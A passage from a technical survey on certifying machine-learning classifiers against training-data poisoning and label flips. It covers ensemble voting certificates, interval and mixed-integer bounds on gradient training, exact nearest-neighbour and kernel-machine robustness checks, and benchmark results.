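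For adware, the plan with the fewest flips uses four to turn model 1 and three to turn model 4. That closes the gap by three, and adware wins 3 to 2. For harmless, the plan with the fewest flips uses ten, six to turn model 2 to harmless and four to turn model 1 to adware. The attacker therefore needs at least seven flips, so the certified radius is six instead of one.

With hundreds of models, there are too many plans to list. But choosing the best one is a form of the knapsack problem, in which one picks items with different weights and values to reach a target value with the least total weight. For each model, the attacker can choose one of a few options, each of which closes the gap by 0, 1 or 2. A program can go through the models one at a time and record the least poisoning needed to close the gap by each possible amount. This takes about k² steps for each rival.

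The calculation compares each rival only with the current winner. In the harmless plan above, adware ties with harmless, so harmless may not win. Mohgaonkar and colleagues prove that this doesn't affect the certificate. If a third label wins instead, the prediction has still changed, and the calculation for that label will find a plan that needs the same amount of poisoning or less.

Lower bounds on the flip counts are enough. If the defender knows only that a model needs at least four flips, using four gives a certificate that is sound but perhaps too small. Setting every count to one gives the plain certificate. EnsembleCert can therefore use any method that certifies a single model against label flips, and Mohgaonkar and colleagues tried it with the smoothed linear classifiers of Rosenfeld and colleagues as voters. In the main EnsembleCert experiments, Mohgaonkar and colleagues used idealised,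 infinitely wide neural networks, for which they could calculate close upper and lower limits on the counts.

### Ten parts against a thousand

Splitting the data into more parts raises the largest certificate that plain voting can give, but it weakens the individual models. EnsembleCert changes this trade-off by using knowledge of the models, since changing the vote of one trained on a large part can take many label flips. On CIFAR-10, with image features learned without labels, it certified a median of 219 flips with ten parts and 173 with 1,000. With 1,000 parts, knowledge of the models no longer helped, because a single flip could change the votes of enough of them. Ten parts with EnsembleCert therefore withstand 26.5% more flips than 1,000 parts with plain voting. On MNIST, the median was 356 flips with 12 parts and 82 with 1,200.

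These comparisons keep the type of base model fixed. Levine and Feizi's ensemble of 1,000 networks had a median of 392 label flips on CIFAR-10, and their 1,200 MNIST networks had a median of 485. Their medians also cover the whole test set, while Mohgaonkar and colleagues count only images the model classifies correctly, which raises the median. So the experiments show that some learners don't need heavy partitioning, but they do not achieve the largest label-flip certificates on these datasets.

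The benefit also depends on how strongly training penalizes a model for fitting its labels too closely. The CIFAR-10 result uses a strong penalty (λ = 100). With λ = 0.01, a few bad labels could change the prediction of even a model trained on a large part, EnsembleCert added little, and using more parts gave larger certificates. The pattern reversed somewhere between λ = 1 and λ = 5.

Certification takes longer than with plain voting. On CIFAR-10, it took about five seconds per image with 50 parts and almost two minutes with 500.

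For ordinary finite-width networks, Mohgaonkar and colleagues took the flip counts from an earlier version of Sosnin and colleagues' bounds on gradient training. Sosnin and colleagues had suggested combining their approach with partition voting. The combination improved certified accuracy on CIFAR-10, but the base models were linear, and the calculation was too slow to test more than a small number of parts.

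EnsembleCert's results cover only label flips, so the company whose customers submit the files cannot use them. The knapsack step would work for other attacks if someone could count how many altered or inserted examples each model withstands. Mohgaonkar and colleagues suggest trying it for small alterations to the inputs, but they note that there is still no efficient way to get those counts.

Mohgaonkar and colleagues also found that a single model trained on all the data had much higher certified accuracy than the ensembles. On MNIST-1-7, the single model still had nearly 80% at a budget where the best ensemble, with ten parts, had fallen to zero. One likely reason is that each label has less influence on a model trained on 13,007 labels than on one trained on 1,300, and an attacker only has to change the predictions of enough smaller models to change the ensemble's vote.

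## Can ordinary neural-network training be certified without changing the method?

Abstract Gradient Training, by Sosnin and colleagues, certifies a single neural network trained in the usual way, whereas voting certificates apply only to an ensemble that a company has to build for the purpose. The method resembles Antidote, which runs a tree learner once on a compact description of all the nearby datasets. Abstract Gradient Training instead describes a region that contains every model that training could produce from a nearby dataset.

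### From datasets to parameters

A neural network computes a score for each label, using a long list of adjustable numbers, its parameters. Write θ for the whole list. Training starts from some initial θ and improves it in many small steps. For each step, the learner takes a batch of b training examples and computes a gradient for each one. The gradient gives the rate at which the loss, a measure of the network's error on that example, rises as each parameter rises. The learner then moves the parameters against the average gradient:

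new θ = θ − α · (g₁ + g₂ + … + g_b) / b,

where gᵢ is the gradient for example i and α is the learning rate, which controls the size of the step.

Let θ(T′) be the parameters at the end of training on the dataset T′. A valid parameter region is any set Θ that contains θ(T′) for every T′ in the neighbourhood of T. Let J be a measure of harm, such as how far the score for "harmless" exceeds the score for "malicious" on one file. Then

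(largest J(θ(T′)) over all T′ in the neighbourhood) ≤ (largest J(θ) over all θ in Θ).

This holds because training on the worst dataset produces parameters in Θ. The right side can be larger, since Θ may also contain parameters that no nearby dataset produces. But it is much easier to calculate, because Θ can have a simple shape, while the left side requires a training run for every nearby dataset.

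To certify the label of x, one calculates the range of each label's score over all θ in Θ. If the lowest score for the predicted label is above the highest score for every other label, no nearby dataset can change the prediction. Unlike with Antidote, the company does the main calculation only once, during training, and can then use Θ for every file.

The same region can also cover backdoor attacks, in which the attacker poisons the training data and later adds a trigger, such as a small pattern, to the input. To cover these attacks, the company calculates the scores over all θ in Θ and all permitted versions of x. The voting certificates of Levine and Feizi assume that x stays fixed.

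### One training step

The simplest region is a box, which has one interval for each parameter. At the start of training, every interval has zero width because the proof fixes the random seed and the order of the data. Each training step needs four calculations.

The first is the forward pass, in which the network turns an input into scores. Each layer multiplies its inputs by weights, adds constants and, in the networks considered here, replaces negative results with zero. The method does the same with intervals in place of the weights and constants. If the attacker can alter the training input, that input is an interval too. Sosnin and colleagues also adapt a more elaborate method, CROWN, which bounds the scores with linear functions. CROWN tends to give narrower ranges than interval arithmetic for deep networks but wider ones for shallow, wide networks, so in most of their experiments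 they run both methods and keep the narrower range.

Ordinary training then computes the gradients by working backwards from the loss through the layers, multiplying factors at each layer. All these factors now have intervals, so interval multiplication gives each example i a range [lowᵢ, highᵢ] for its gradient with respect to each parameter.

The third calculation covers the n examples in the batch that the attacker may have changed. If the neighbourhood allows removals, the average gradient is highest when the n examples with the smallest gradients are missing. Its upper limit is therefore

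(sum of the b − n largest highᵢ) / (b − n).

Replacement is harder, because an arbitrary new example could have an arbitrarily large gradient. The learner therefore has to clip the gradients, which means that it replaces any value above a chosen limit κ with κ and any value below −κ with −κ. At worst, the n smallest gradients disappear and n new ones equal κ, so the upper limit is

(sum of the b − n largest highᵢ + nκ) / b.

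Clipping is unnecessary if the attacker can only alter labels or move inputs by a small amount. The method calculates how much such a change could raise each example's gradient and adds the n largest increases. The lower limits work the same way in all three cases.

The last calculation updates the box. The new lower end of each interval is the old lower end minus α times the highest average gradient, and the new upper end is the old upper end minus α times the lowest average gradient. If the old box contained every reachable θ, so does the new one. Repeating this argument for every step proves that the final box contains every θ that training could reach.

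The budget n applies to each batch separately, so the certificate covers n changes in every batch. If the attacker has a fixed total budget, however, the certificate covers only n changes across the whole dataset, since all of them might fall in one batch.

The removal version needs no clipping, and it is enough for the company with the malware detector, whose attacker inserts files. When Sosnin and colleagues compared neighbourhoods on a small artificial dataset, removal gave the narrowest bounds and replacement the widest.

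### How the box widens

The smallest possible model has one parameter, θ, and predicts θ for every input. Suppose it learns from four numbers, 0.4, 0.8, 1.1 and 1.5, and the loss is half the squared error, so the gradient for a number y is θ − y. The batch contains all four numbers, gradients are clipped to [−1, 1], the learning rate is 0.1, and θ starts at 1.

The first four gradients are 0.6, 0.2, −0.1 and −0.5. Their average is 0.05, so θ moves to 0.995. If an attacker replaces one of the numbers, its gradient can change by at most 2, from one end of [−1, 1] to the other. The average then changes by at most 0.5, and θ by at most 0.05.

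The actual gradients give a slightly tighter bound. The highest average comes from replacing −0.5 with 1, which gives 1.7/4 = 0.425. The lowest comes from replacing 0.6 with −1, which gives −1.4/4 = −0.35. After one step, θ therefore lies between 1 − 0.0425 = 0.9575 and 1 + 0.035 = 1.035.

In the second step, θ is already uncertain, so even the gradients of the unpoisoned numbers have ranges. For example, the gradient for 0.4 lies between 0.5575 and 0.635. The method has to allow for these ranges and for another replacement in the current batch. The table compares the computed range with the true range, which comes from following the most harmful replacement in each direction.

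| Steps | Computed range of θ | Computed width | True range of θ | True width |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.958 to 1.035 | 0.08 | 0.958 to 1.035 | 0.08 |
| 2 | 0.912 to 1.073 | 0.16 | 0.918 to 1.067 | 0.15 |
| 5 | 0.759 to 1.209 | 0.45 | 0.817 to 1.151 | 0.33 |
| 10 | 0.426 to 1.521 | 1.10 | 0.693 to 1.253 | 0.56 |
| 20 | −0.500 to 2.436 | 2.94 | 0.553 to 1.369 | 0.82 |

However long training continues, the true width stays below 1.04. The computed width eventually grows by 0.2 with every step.

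The difference comes from the subtraction in the update. If two training runs see the same examples but have different values of θ, the run with the higher θ has larger gradients, so its θ decreases more and the two runs get closer. Interval arithmetic doesn't track this link between θ and its gradient. It subtracts the largest gradient, which belongs to the highest θ, from the lowest θ, which widens the interval. *MIBP-Cert* (Lorenz, Kwiatkowska and Fritz, 2024) describes the general problem: after each update, the width of a parameter's interval is its old width plus the width of the gradient term, so it can never shrink.

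With many parameters, another source of error is that the method picks the worst n examples separately for each parameter, while a real attacker has to choose one set for all of them. The box also includes combinations of parameter values that no single dataset could produce.

### Tighter regions

Polytopes, regions with flat faces, can rule out some of these combinations. A box can only limit each parameter separately, while a polytope can also limit, for example, the sum of two parameters to at most 3. The region has the form {θ : Aθ ≤ c}, where each row of A and the matching entry of c describe one face. Finding the faces requires solving optimisation problems at each step.

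Mixed-integer regions are more precise still. They include yes-or-no variables, such as whether the attacker changed a certain example or whether a network unit outputs zero. A mixed-integer problem that also keeps every product of two unknowns can describe a training step exactly. Linear problems are easier to solve, but they replace those products with looser linear limits and let the yes-or-no variables take fractional values, so an attacker with a budget of one label flip could half-flip two labels.

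Sosnin and colleagues compared the options on 128 points arranged in two interlocking half-moons. They trained a linear classifier with ten parameters on cubic combinations of the coordinates. Training took 14 steps, and the attacker could flip one label. Each method produced an interval for every final parameter. The table gives the total width of the ten intervals, first when the method handled one step at a time and then when it treated the whole run as a single problem.

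| Method | Width, step by step | Time | Width, whole run | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Interval arithmetic | 339.7 | 2.2 s | – | – |
| Linear | 311.3 | 66 s | 207.7 | 157 s |
| Quadratic, fractional choices | 296.4 | 4,418 s | 201.9 | 33,157 s |
| Mixed-integer linear | 207.5 | 355 s | 16.6 | 9,020 s |
| Mixed-integer quadratic | 198.5 | 290 s | 15.3 | 3,240 s |

Most of the improvement requires both using yes-or-no variables and analyzing the whole training run at once. Together they reduce the total width of the intervals to about 15, compared with about 200 for either alone. For the most precise version, a comparison with all 128 possible flips showed that some flip reaches each end of every interval. However, encoding the whole run exactly took almost an hour for a model with ten parameters.

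Intermediate choices were slower. Handling five steps at a time with the most precise method took about 15 hours and gave a width of 52.2. One likely reason is that the whole run starts from a single known θ, while each later group of steps starts from a wide box, so the solver must consider many more cases.

### Exact steps with MIBP-Cert

MIBP-Cert, the method of Lorenz and colleagues, compromises by solving each training step exactly, then reducing the result to a box before starting the next. At each step, it solves two optimisation problems per parameter to find the lowest and highest new values. In the one-parameter example, this would recover the true ranges in the table, because the subtraction no longer treats θ and its gradient as independent. With more parameters, the box still discards any relationships between the parameters after each step.

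A small network in their paper shows how exact computation within a step gives tighter bounds. Two inputs, x₁ and x₂, each lie in [0, 2]. One unit computes their sum, another computes x₁ − x₂ and replaces negative results with zero, and the output is the second unit minus the first. The sum lies in [0, 4] and the second unit in [0, 2], so interval arithmetic puts the output in [−4, 2]. But the second unit can never exceed the sum, because x₂ is never negative, so the exact range is [−4, 0].

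Lorenz and colleagues compared their method with Abstract Gradient Training and with FullCert, their own earlier interval method, on the half-moons problem. The network had two layers and 20 hidden units, and the attacker could move every training point by up to ε in each coordinate. The table shows certified accuracy, averaged over several random seeds.

| Method | ε = 0.0001 | ε = 0.001 | ε = 0.01 |
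|---|---|---|---|
| Abstract Gradient Training | 83.8% | 82.3% | 69.0% |
| FullCert | 83.9% | 82.2% | 71.5% |
| MIBP-Cert | 83.3% | 82.0% | 81.4% |

Exact steps make no difference for tiny alterations, but they make a large difference at ε = 0.01. The comparison may somewhat understate the performance of Abstract Gradient Training, because Lorenz and colleagues left out the polynomial features and the wider gap between the classes that its developers had used.

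On a breast-cancer dataset with 30 features, MIBP-Cert certified 94% of test cases as correct at ε = 0.001 and 51% at ε = 0.01, compared with 83% and 38% for FullCert.

The precision takes a lot of computation. At the smallest ε on the half-moons dataset, one pass over the data took 19 seconds, compared with 0.04 seconds or less for the interval methods. Larger alterations take even more because more of the network's units could be either on or off. In the first two training steps with a batch of 100, the solver explored 116 branches at ε = 0.01 and 174,552 at ε = 0.1.

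Lorenz and colleagues also argue that exact steps keep the bounds from growing without limit, as FullCert's sometimes did. Their argument assumes a convex (bowl-shaped) loss, which networks with hidden layers generally don't have, but they saw no such growth in their experiments.

Sosnin and colleagues describe the attacker in this work as more limited than the one in their own. In the half-moons and medical experiments, the attacker can shift every training example slightly but cannot replace a few of them with entirely different ones. A guarantee against this attacker would not help the company, since an inserted file is not a slightly shifted version of an honest one. Lorenz and colleagues say their formulation allows many other restrictions, including a limit on the number of altered examples, but they support that limit only when the whole dataset forms one batch.

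This flexibility is useful for honest errors. Lorenz and colleagues trained a network on a survey of 714 adults over 50 to predict how often people visit a doctor. Some respondents had not answered the question about mental health. MIBP-Cert certified that 98.6% of test predictions could not change, whatever valid answers replaced the missing ones. The share was 91.5% if people might also have rated their mental health one level too high. But the model was right only 56.3% of the time.

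### Experiments on larger tasks

The largest experiments use interval boxes. *Certified Robustness to Data Poisoning in Gradient-Based Training* (Sosnin, Müller and colleagues, 2024) introduced the method and tested it on four tasks.

| Task | Examples in dataset | Part of the model that learns | Batch size | Passes over the data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Household electricity use | 2,049,280 | Network with one hidden layer of 50 units | 10,000 | 1 |
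| MNIST digits | 60,000 | Linear model on 32 features | 60,000 | 3 |
| Retinal scans | 97,477 | Dense part of a small image network | 6,000 | 2 |
| Steering angles from road images | 31,573 | Dense layers of a larger image network | 10,000 | 2 |

For electricity use, the network predicts a number, so the certificate gives an upper limit on its average squared error. The limit remained informative even when the attacker could slightly alter every training example. It was looser for wider or deeper networks and tighter for larger batches. A higher learning rate sped up learning but also loosened the limit faster.

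In Sosnin and colleagues' MNIST experiment, the attacker could flip labels but not change images, so they could safely reduce each image to 32 numbers before training, without using the labels. Each batch contained the entire training set, so training took only three steps. The model's certified accuracy was higher than that of randomised smoothing for small numbers of flips, but it never exceeded that of Levine and Feizi's voting ensemble of 3,000 models. Training and certification took a few seconds, while training the ensemble takes many hours.

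The retinal task shows how a company might use the method when it trusts most of its data. The researchers first trained a network to tell normal scans from abnormal ones, leaving out a condition called drusen. They then added scans with drusen, which an attacker might have poisoned, and updated only the dense part of the network. Half the scans in each batch of 6,000 were new. The box has zero width at the start of this second stage because the first stage used only trusted data.

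When about 600 labels per batch, a fifth of the new scans, could be wrong, the guaranteed accuracy fell to that of the network before the second stage. Beyond that point, the certificate no longer rules out that the new data made the network worse. The same happened when about 500 images per batch could be altered by up to ε = 0.02. The researchers also considered backdoors and found the network fragile even without poisoning. Altering the test images by ε = 0.009 brought the certified accuracy below 50%.

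The steering network trained on five videos, then on a sixth with difficult lighting. Its predictions improved, but the limit on its error became looser as more steering angles could be wrong. The rate of loosening depended strongly on how wrong each angle could be.

Wrong labels can loosen the bounds much more than slightly altered inputs. With a network of 128 hidden units on the half-moons dataset, allowing five flipped labels per batch made the bounds about as wide as allowing 200 slightly moved points. A flip changes a label from 0 to 1 or from 1 to 0, while a moved point changes by at most ε.

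Sosnin and colleagues say that calculating the box typically less than doubles training time. Their measurements fit this for MNIST, where a step took 1.6 seconds instead of 1.1, and for steering, where it took 53 seconds instead of 42. But a step took slightly more than twice as long for electricity use, and almost ten times as long for the retinal scans (0.96 seconds instead of 0.10).

### When the bounds stop being informative

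Mohgaonkar and colleagues object that the bounds become vacuous after a few training steps, especially when there are many labels. A vacuous bound can't rule out any prediction, so it certifies nothing. They also say the method has been tested only on small networks. The steering network is larger than this suggests, but its image-processing layers stayed fixed, so the box had to cover only the last few layers.

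Having many labels is a problem because interval bounds ignore the fact that the labels' probabilities must add up to 1. The softmax function computes these probabilities from the network's scores, and the gradient of the usual loss depends on them. If there are ten labels and each score lies in [−1, 1], interval bounds put each label's probability between about 0.01 and 0.45. The ten upper bounds add up to 4.5, compared with 1.76 for two labels. The excess widens the bounds on the gradients, which widens the next box.

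Sosnin and colleagues largely accept the criticism. They say that useful guarantees often require larger batches or fewer passes over the data than usual, and that guarantees are weaker when a model chooses among many labels than when it chooses between two or predicts a number. They hope that more expressive regions will help. In later work on exact certification, they acknowledge that both Abstract Gradient Training and MIBP-Cert can give vacuous or overly conservative bounds.

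Large batches help because each poisoned example has less effect on a step. In the one-parameter example, replacing one of four numbers moved θ by at most 0.05 in a step. With one replacement among 4,000 numbers, the limit would be 0.00005. Fewer steps help because the box has less time to widen. But taking three steps, each on all 60,000 MNIST images, is far from normal practice, where training usually takes thousands of steps on much smaller batches. The method can analyse an ordinary learning algorithm without changing it, except for adding clipping when the attacker can replace examples. However, a company may have to choose unusual settings to get a useful certificate.

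Sosnin and colleagues also note that they aimed to analyse existing learners, not to design a robust one. A company that already has a network and wants to know how much a few bad labels could have changed it may find a weak certificate for that network more relevant than a strong one for an ensemble it does not use.

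## When can robustness be decided exactly, with a counterexample if it fails?

Antidote left 62 of 100 handwritten digits undecided in its main MNIST-1-7 test. For every input x, an exact method either proves that the label of x cannot change or returns a counterexample, a training set in the neighbourhood that gives x a different label.

In the removal neighbourhood, a counterexample is a list of at most n training examples whose deletion changes the label. The company could ask an analyst to check those examples before it trusts the prediction. The list doesn't show that anyone poisoned the data.

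Exact answers exist for only a few learners, and are easiest to get when the learner predicts by combining its training examples in a simple way.

### Votes among stored examples

A nearest-neighbour classifier has no parameters to train. It stores the training set, finds the K stored examples closest to x and returns their most common label. (K is a number of neighbours here, unlike k, the number of base models.)

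In K-nearest-neighbour voting, changing one training example changes at most one of the K votes. An example inserted near x replaces the furthest neighbour, and a deleted neighbour is replaced by the next nearest example. Altering an example also replaces at most one neighbour, whereas in partition voting it can affect two base models. *Certified Robustness of Nearest Neighbors against Data Poisoning and Backdoor Attacks* (Jia, Liu and colleagues, 2020) therefore certifies predictions from the vote gap alone. Its formula is equivalent to the one for partition voting, with neighbours in place of base models, except that an altered example counts as one change instead of two.

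The proof also needs a fixed rule for ordering examples that are equally far from x. Ranking them by a hash of their contents works, because the attacker's examples then cannot change the order of the honest ones.

Jia and colleagues also certify a variant in which every stored example within a fixed distance of x gets a vote. On MNIST with 1,000 poisoned examples, its certified accuracy was 22.9% higher than bagging's and 40.8% higher than partition voting's. Part of this lead comes from certifying several test inputs together. Inserting an example can add a vote for another label at many inputs, but deleting one can remove a vote for the predicted label only at inputs where that prediction matches the example's label.

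Suppose two inputs have different predicted labels, each label leads by five votes and would lose a tie, and the attacker can alter three training examples. The altered examples can add three rival votes at both inputs, which cuts each lead to two. Removing the originals takes away at most three winning votes across the two inputs, and overturning both predictions would require removing four. At least one prediction therefore survives, although the attacker could overturn either one alone. On MNIST, certifying inputs together in this way raised certified accuracy by 15.1% at 1,000 poisoned examples.

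### When the data also determine K

K is usually chosen from the training data too, by cross-validation. Standard software splits T into groups, uses each candidate K to predict the labels in each group from the other groups, and keeps the K with the lowest average error. An inserted file nowhere near x can therefore change K from 3 to 5, and the two extra neighbours can change the label. The bound of Jia and colleagues assumes K is fixed, so it does not cover this case. In *Systematic Testing of the Data-Poisoning Robustness of KNN*, Li, Wang and Wang (2023) treat the choice of K as part of the learner and try to decide robustness for every dataset in the removal neighbourhood.

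The method begins with a quick check on label counts. If at most n examples are missing, the K nearest that remain must all come from the K + n nearest in T. For each K that cross-validation might choose, the check takes those K + n examples, removes n that have the winning label and tests whether that label still wins. If the same label wins for every K, the prediction is robust and there is no need to run cross-validation. Suppose n = 2 and K may be 1 or 3. If the five files closest to x are all malicious, "malicious" wins for both values of K whichever two files are missing.

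Like Antidote, this check uses a compact description. It tracks how many examples of each label are missing, and ignores which ones they are.

If the check fails, the method narrows the search. For each K, it finds the smallest number of nearby removals that could overturn the label. Allowing more removals never makes the label harder to overturn, so a binary search finds this number in about eight tries when n = 180. If the number is greater than n, no counterexample can have that K. Otherwise, any counterexample with that K must be missing at least that many of the K + n nearest examples, so the method can skip datasets missing fewer.

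The method then goes through the remaining datasets one by one, choosing K again for each and predicting the label of x. Cross-validation on 60,000 MNIST images can take 30 minutes, so the method stores the errors it made on T and rechecks only the examples that a removal might affect. If the label changes, the method stops with a counterexample. If no datasets remain, it has proved robustness, and if time runs out first, robustness is undecided.

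With two removals allowed from the 135 training flowers in Iris, Li and colleagues also tried every possible dataset, which took an average of 51 minutes per test input. The narrowed search took five seconds and gave the same answers, with 14 predictions robust and one not. With three removals, trying every dataset left 14 of the 15 test inputs undecided at a two-hour limit, while the narrowed search left one undecided.

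The table gives results for larger budgets, as percentages of test inputs. The last column is for an earlier method that could certify predictions but not find counterexamples.

| Dataset | Removals allowed | Certified | Counterexample found | Undecided | Undecided by earlier method |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Iris | 3 | 86.6 | 6.7 | 6.7 | 26.7 |
| Digits | 16 | 80.0 | 19.0 | 1.0 | 19.4 |
| Letter | 190 | 5.6 | 94.4 | 0.0 | 94.5 |
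| MNIST | 180 | 75.0 | 23.0 | 2.0 | 25.0 |
| CIFAR-10 | 150 | 36.0 | 64.0 | 0.0 | 64.0 |

Except on Iris, the earlier method had already certified nearly every robust prediction, but its users could not have known this. On CIFAR-10, every prediction it failed to certify turned out not to be robust. Finding this out took an average of 558 seconds per photograph instead of one.

The Letter dataset has about 730 training examples for each of 26 printed letters. A budget of 190 removals can therefore delete a quarter of one letter's examples, which may explain why so few predictions survive.

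The bound of Jia and colleagues certified nothing on Iris, Digits or Letter, but it covers a stronger attacker, who can also insert examples. With K = 1, inserting one example into T can change the label, so any bound that allows insertions must give a radius of zero. The label can still stay the same after many removals. The company with the malware detector only has to consider removals, so it could use the method of Li and colleagues if nearest neighbours detect malware well enough.

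### The smallest poisoning of a linear classifier

A linear classifier multiplies each feature of x by a weight, adds up the results and a constant b, and returns the sign of the total, +1 or −1. Finding the smallest poisoning can be hard even for a model this simple. In *On Robustness of Linear Classifiers to Targeted Data Poisoning*, Gupta, Prabhu and colleagues (2025) consider an attacker who can flip labels and knows only that the victim will train some linear classifier. They define robustness r as the smallest number of flips after which some linear classifier fits every training label and gives x the label the attacker wants.

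They prove that deciding whether r is below a given number is NP-complete. A proposed solution to such a problem can be checked quickly, but no known algorithm solves every large case quickly. A fast algorithm for one NP-complete problem would give fast algorithms for all the others.

The proof converts a known NP-complete problem, vertex cover, into a poisoning problem. In vertex cover, one has a set of points, some of them joined by lines, and has to choose as few points as possible so that every line has at least one chosen end. Gupta and colleagues build a dataset with one feature for each point and one extra feature:

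- For each point, a training example has a 1 in that point's feature and the label −1.
- For each line, a training example has a 1 in the features of both its ends and in the extra feature, and the label +1.
- The test input has a 1 only in the extra feature, and the attacker wants it to get −1.

We start with b = 0, where the classifier needs a negative weight on the extra feature to give the test input −1. Each line's example must still score at least zero, so at least one end of the line needs a positive weight. The example for that end then gets +1, so the attacker has to flip its label. The flipped points therefore include an end of every line. Flipping the label of a line's example instead never saves a flip, because flipping one of its ends works equally well. The smallest number of flips is therefore the size of the smallest vertex cover, which is two for a triangle.

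The published proof sketch does not properly handle other values of b. With b = −1 and every weight at 0.9, the classifier fits all the original labels and already gives the test input −1, so the attacker needs no flips. Adding many examples with all features at zero and the label +1 repairs the construction, because a negative b would then require flipping all of their labels, and the argument works for any b that is zero or positive.

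Exact answers take too long to compute on large datasets, so Gupta and colleagues calculate lower and upper bounds on r. For the lower bound, they split the training set into small parts, use an integer-programming solver to find the fewest flips for each part, and add up the results. The best set of flips for the whole dataset also solves the problem for each part, so the sum cannot exceed r.

The upper bound on r comes from training a linear classifier on the original examples plus copies of x with the attacker's label, using one more copy than there are original examples. If the classifier gives x that label, flipping the labels of all the original examples it gets wrong makes it fit the data perfectly. The number of those flips is therefore at least r.

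The table below shows four of the 15 datasets they tested. The last column gives how often a linear classifier retrained on the flipped labels assigned x the attacker's label.

| Dataset | Training examples | Average lower bound | Average upper bound | Success after retraining |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits (0 and 4) | 1,404 | 0.03 | 10.79 | 17% |
| Emotions in text (BERT features) | 11,678 | 560 | 2,153 | 97% |
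| Loan applications | 11,200 | 111 | 3,548 | 93% |
| Census income | 80,136 | 87 | 2,542 | 33% |

The bounds are usually far apart. On the census data, the lower bound was zero for most test inputs but above 500 for 5% of them. Still, for one handwritten 0, changing two training labels from 0 to 4 was enough for some linear classifier to fit the data and classify that 0 as a 4.

The low success rates after retraining come from the definition of r, which requires only that some suitable classifier exists. The victim's learner may choose a different one. The lower bound is also not a certificate for an ordinary linear learner, because it considers only classifiers that fit every training label. Ordinary training often leaves some labels misclassified, and the resulting classifier might give x the attacker's label after fewer than r flips.

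### A whole training run as one problem

Sosnin and colleagues certify one learner with a fixed random seed and data order. In earlier work, they encoded a whole training run as one mixed-integer quadratic program to bound the parameters of a half-moons classifier. The new program also includes the final predictions. Its equations link the data to the gradients, the gradients to the parameters after each step, and the final parameters to the predictions. A solver then searches for the changes to the training data that do the most harm.

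The solver keeps track of the most harmful attack it has found so far and an upper limit, called the dual bound, on the harm any attack could do. It obtains this limit by relaxing the problem, and tightens it by splitting the problem into cases and ruling some of them out. Any solution that satisfies all the equations is a real attack, because it specifies the changed data and the resulting model. Any dual bound is a certificate that no attack can do more harm than that bound. When the harm from the worst attack found equals the dual bound, that value is the exact maximum.

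If the solver runs out of time, any attack it has found and any limit it has proved on the number of errors are still valid. Suppose that on 40 test inputs the solver has found an attack that causes nine errors and has proved that no attack causes more than 14. Accuracy under the worst attack is then between 65% and 77.5%.

Sosnin and colleagues use separate methods to speed up finding attacks and tightening the dual bound. To find attacks, they swap a few poisoned examples for clean ones and retrain many versions in parallel on a GPU. To tighten the dual bound, they first calculate narrower limits on the model's scores. When the attacker can replace examples, they also keep the clean examples and the replacements as separate variables, so that only the replacements have wide ranges. On 80 Iris flowers with up to eight replaced, the narrower limits improved the certificate faster but hardly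 helped to find attacks. Adding the GPU search substantially reduced the time to prove that an attack was optimal.

All the experiments use models with a single linear layer. For the half-moons, the researchers trained on 100 points with nine polynomial features and gave the solver one hour per problem. The solver proved optimality only for budgets below six label flips. For budgets of six or more, the dual bound still gave a certificate, but the bound might have been too pessimistic.

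There are about 79 million ways to flip up to five of 100 labels, so for such a small model, retraining on every dataset could get almost as far as the proofs do. For budgets up to about four, the GPU search can sometimes prove optimality by trying every combination. The program has a clearer advantage when the attacker can replace examples with anything in a continuous range, because there are then infinitely many datasets to check.

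Faster, incomplete methods can miss robustness that the exact method proves. In all these experiments, existing incomplete methods gave a certified accuracy of 0%, which Sosnin and colleagues attribute to the datasets being smaller than those in earlier work.

The solver can also find an optimal attack. On 320 diabetes records, where the model predicts how far the disease will progress, it searched for the changes to 50 target values that would most raise the loss during training. The best attack made the loss swing up and down instead of settling.

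### Very wide networks as kernel machines

For neural networks with hidden layers, researchers have obtained exact answers by studying an idealised version with infinitely wide layers. Training such a network is equivalent to training a simpler model called a kernel machine. A kernel is a function that gives a number for each pair of inputs. In the neural tangent kernel, this number is

Q(x, x′) = the average, over random initial parameters, of the dot product of the network's gradients at x and x′.

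Here the gradient measures how fast the network's score changes with each parameter. If x and x′ have similar gradients, a training step that raises the score of one also raises the score of the other. So Q(x, xᵢ) measures how strongly training example i influences the score of x.

With two labels, +1 and −1, and a standard loss called the soft-margin loss, the infinitely wide network gives x the sign of

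Σᵢ yᵢ αᵢ Q(x, xᵢ),

where yᵢ is the label of example i and αᵢ is a weight between 0 and a chosen limit C. This is a support vector machine, an older kind of classifier. The training examples vote as in a nearest-neighbour classifier, but with different weights. The difficulty is that the learner calculates the weights from the labels, so one flip may change all of them.

*Exact Certification of (Graph) Neural Networks Against Label Poisoning* (Sabanayagam, Gosch and colleagues, 2024) introduces LabelCert, a method for deciding exactly whether a model is robust to changes in its training labels. The attacker chooses labels, and the learner then chooses the best weights for those labels, so one optimisation problem sits inside another. The inner problem is convex, so LabelCert can replace it with conditions that identify its solutions exactly. The weight αᵢ of example i must be 0 if yᵢ times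 the example's score is above 1, and its maximum, C, if that product is below 1. If the product is exactly 1, αᵢ can be anything from 0 to C.

Each training example has three yes-or-no variables, which describe its label, whether αᵢ can be above 0 and whether αᵢ can be below C. Because yᵢ has only two possible values, linear inequalities can represent products such as yᵢαᵢ exactly. The resulting mixed-integer linear program finds the label flips that push the score of x furthest towards the other label. The prediction is robust if the score still keeps its sign; otherwise, the solution gives a counterexample by showing which labels to flip. *Provable Robustness of (Graph) Neural Networks Against Data Poisoning and Backdoor Attacks* (2024) already used this kernel approach against altered inputs, but Sabanayagam and colleagues say that the earlier paper's reformulation is not exact.

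LabelCert's experiments use graph neural networks, which classify items with the help of links between them. These networks need few labels, which suits LabelCert because it can handle only a few hundred. In one test, the networks learned from 20 labelled papers on the two largest topics in the citation dataset Cora-ML. Against one flipped label, APPNP had a certified accuracy of 79.1%, compared with 52.8% for GraphSAGE and 22.7% for a plain network that ignored the citations. Because LabelCert is exact, these gaps are real differences in robustness, at least for the infinitely wide versions of the networks. With an incomplete method, they might reflect only how well the method suits each network. The rankings changed from one dataset to another.

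With four flips, none of the predictions survived. Because the method is exact, for every test paper some choice of four flips changes its predicted label. But when Sabanayagam and colleagues had the solver find the one set of flips that changes the most predictions across 50 test papers, more than 40% of the predictions survived four flips for each graph network they plotted. For two of the networks, going from one flip to two reduced the surviving share by more than 25 percentage points, while going from four to five reduced it by only 0.8. The researchers do not know why the losses level off.

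### Making the kernel calculation fast

ScaLabelCert, by Mohgaonkar and colleagues, removes the hard part of this calculation by choosing a small C. Suppose that for every training example i,

C · Σⱼ |Q(xᵢ, xⱼ)| ≤ 1.

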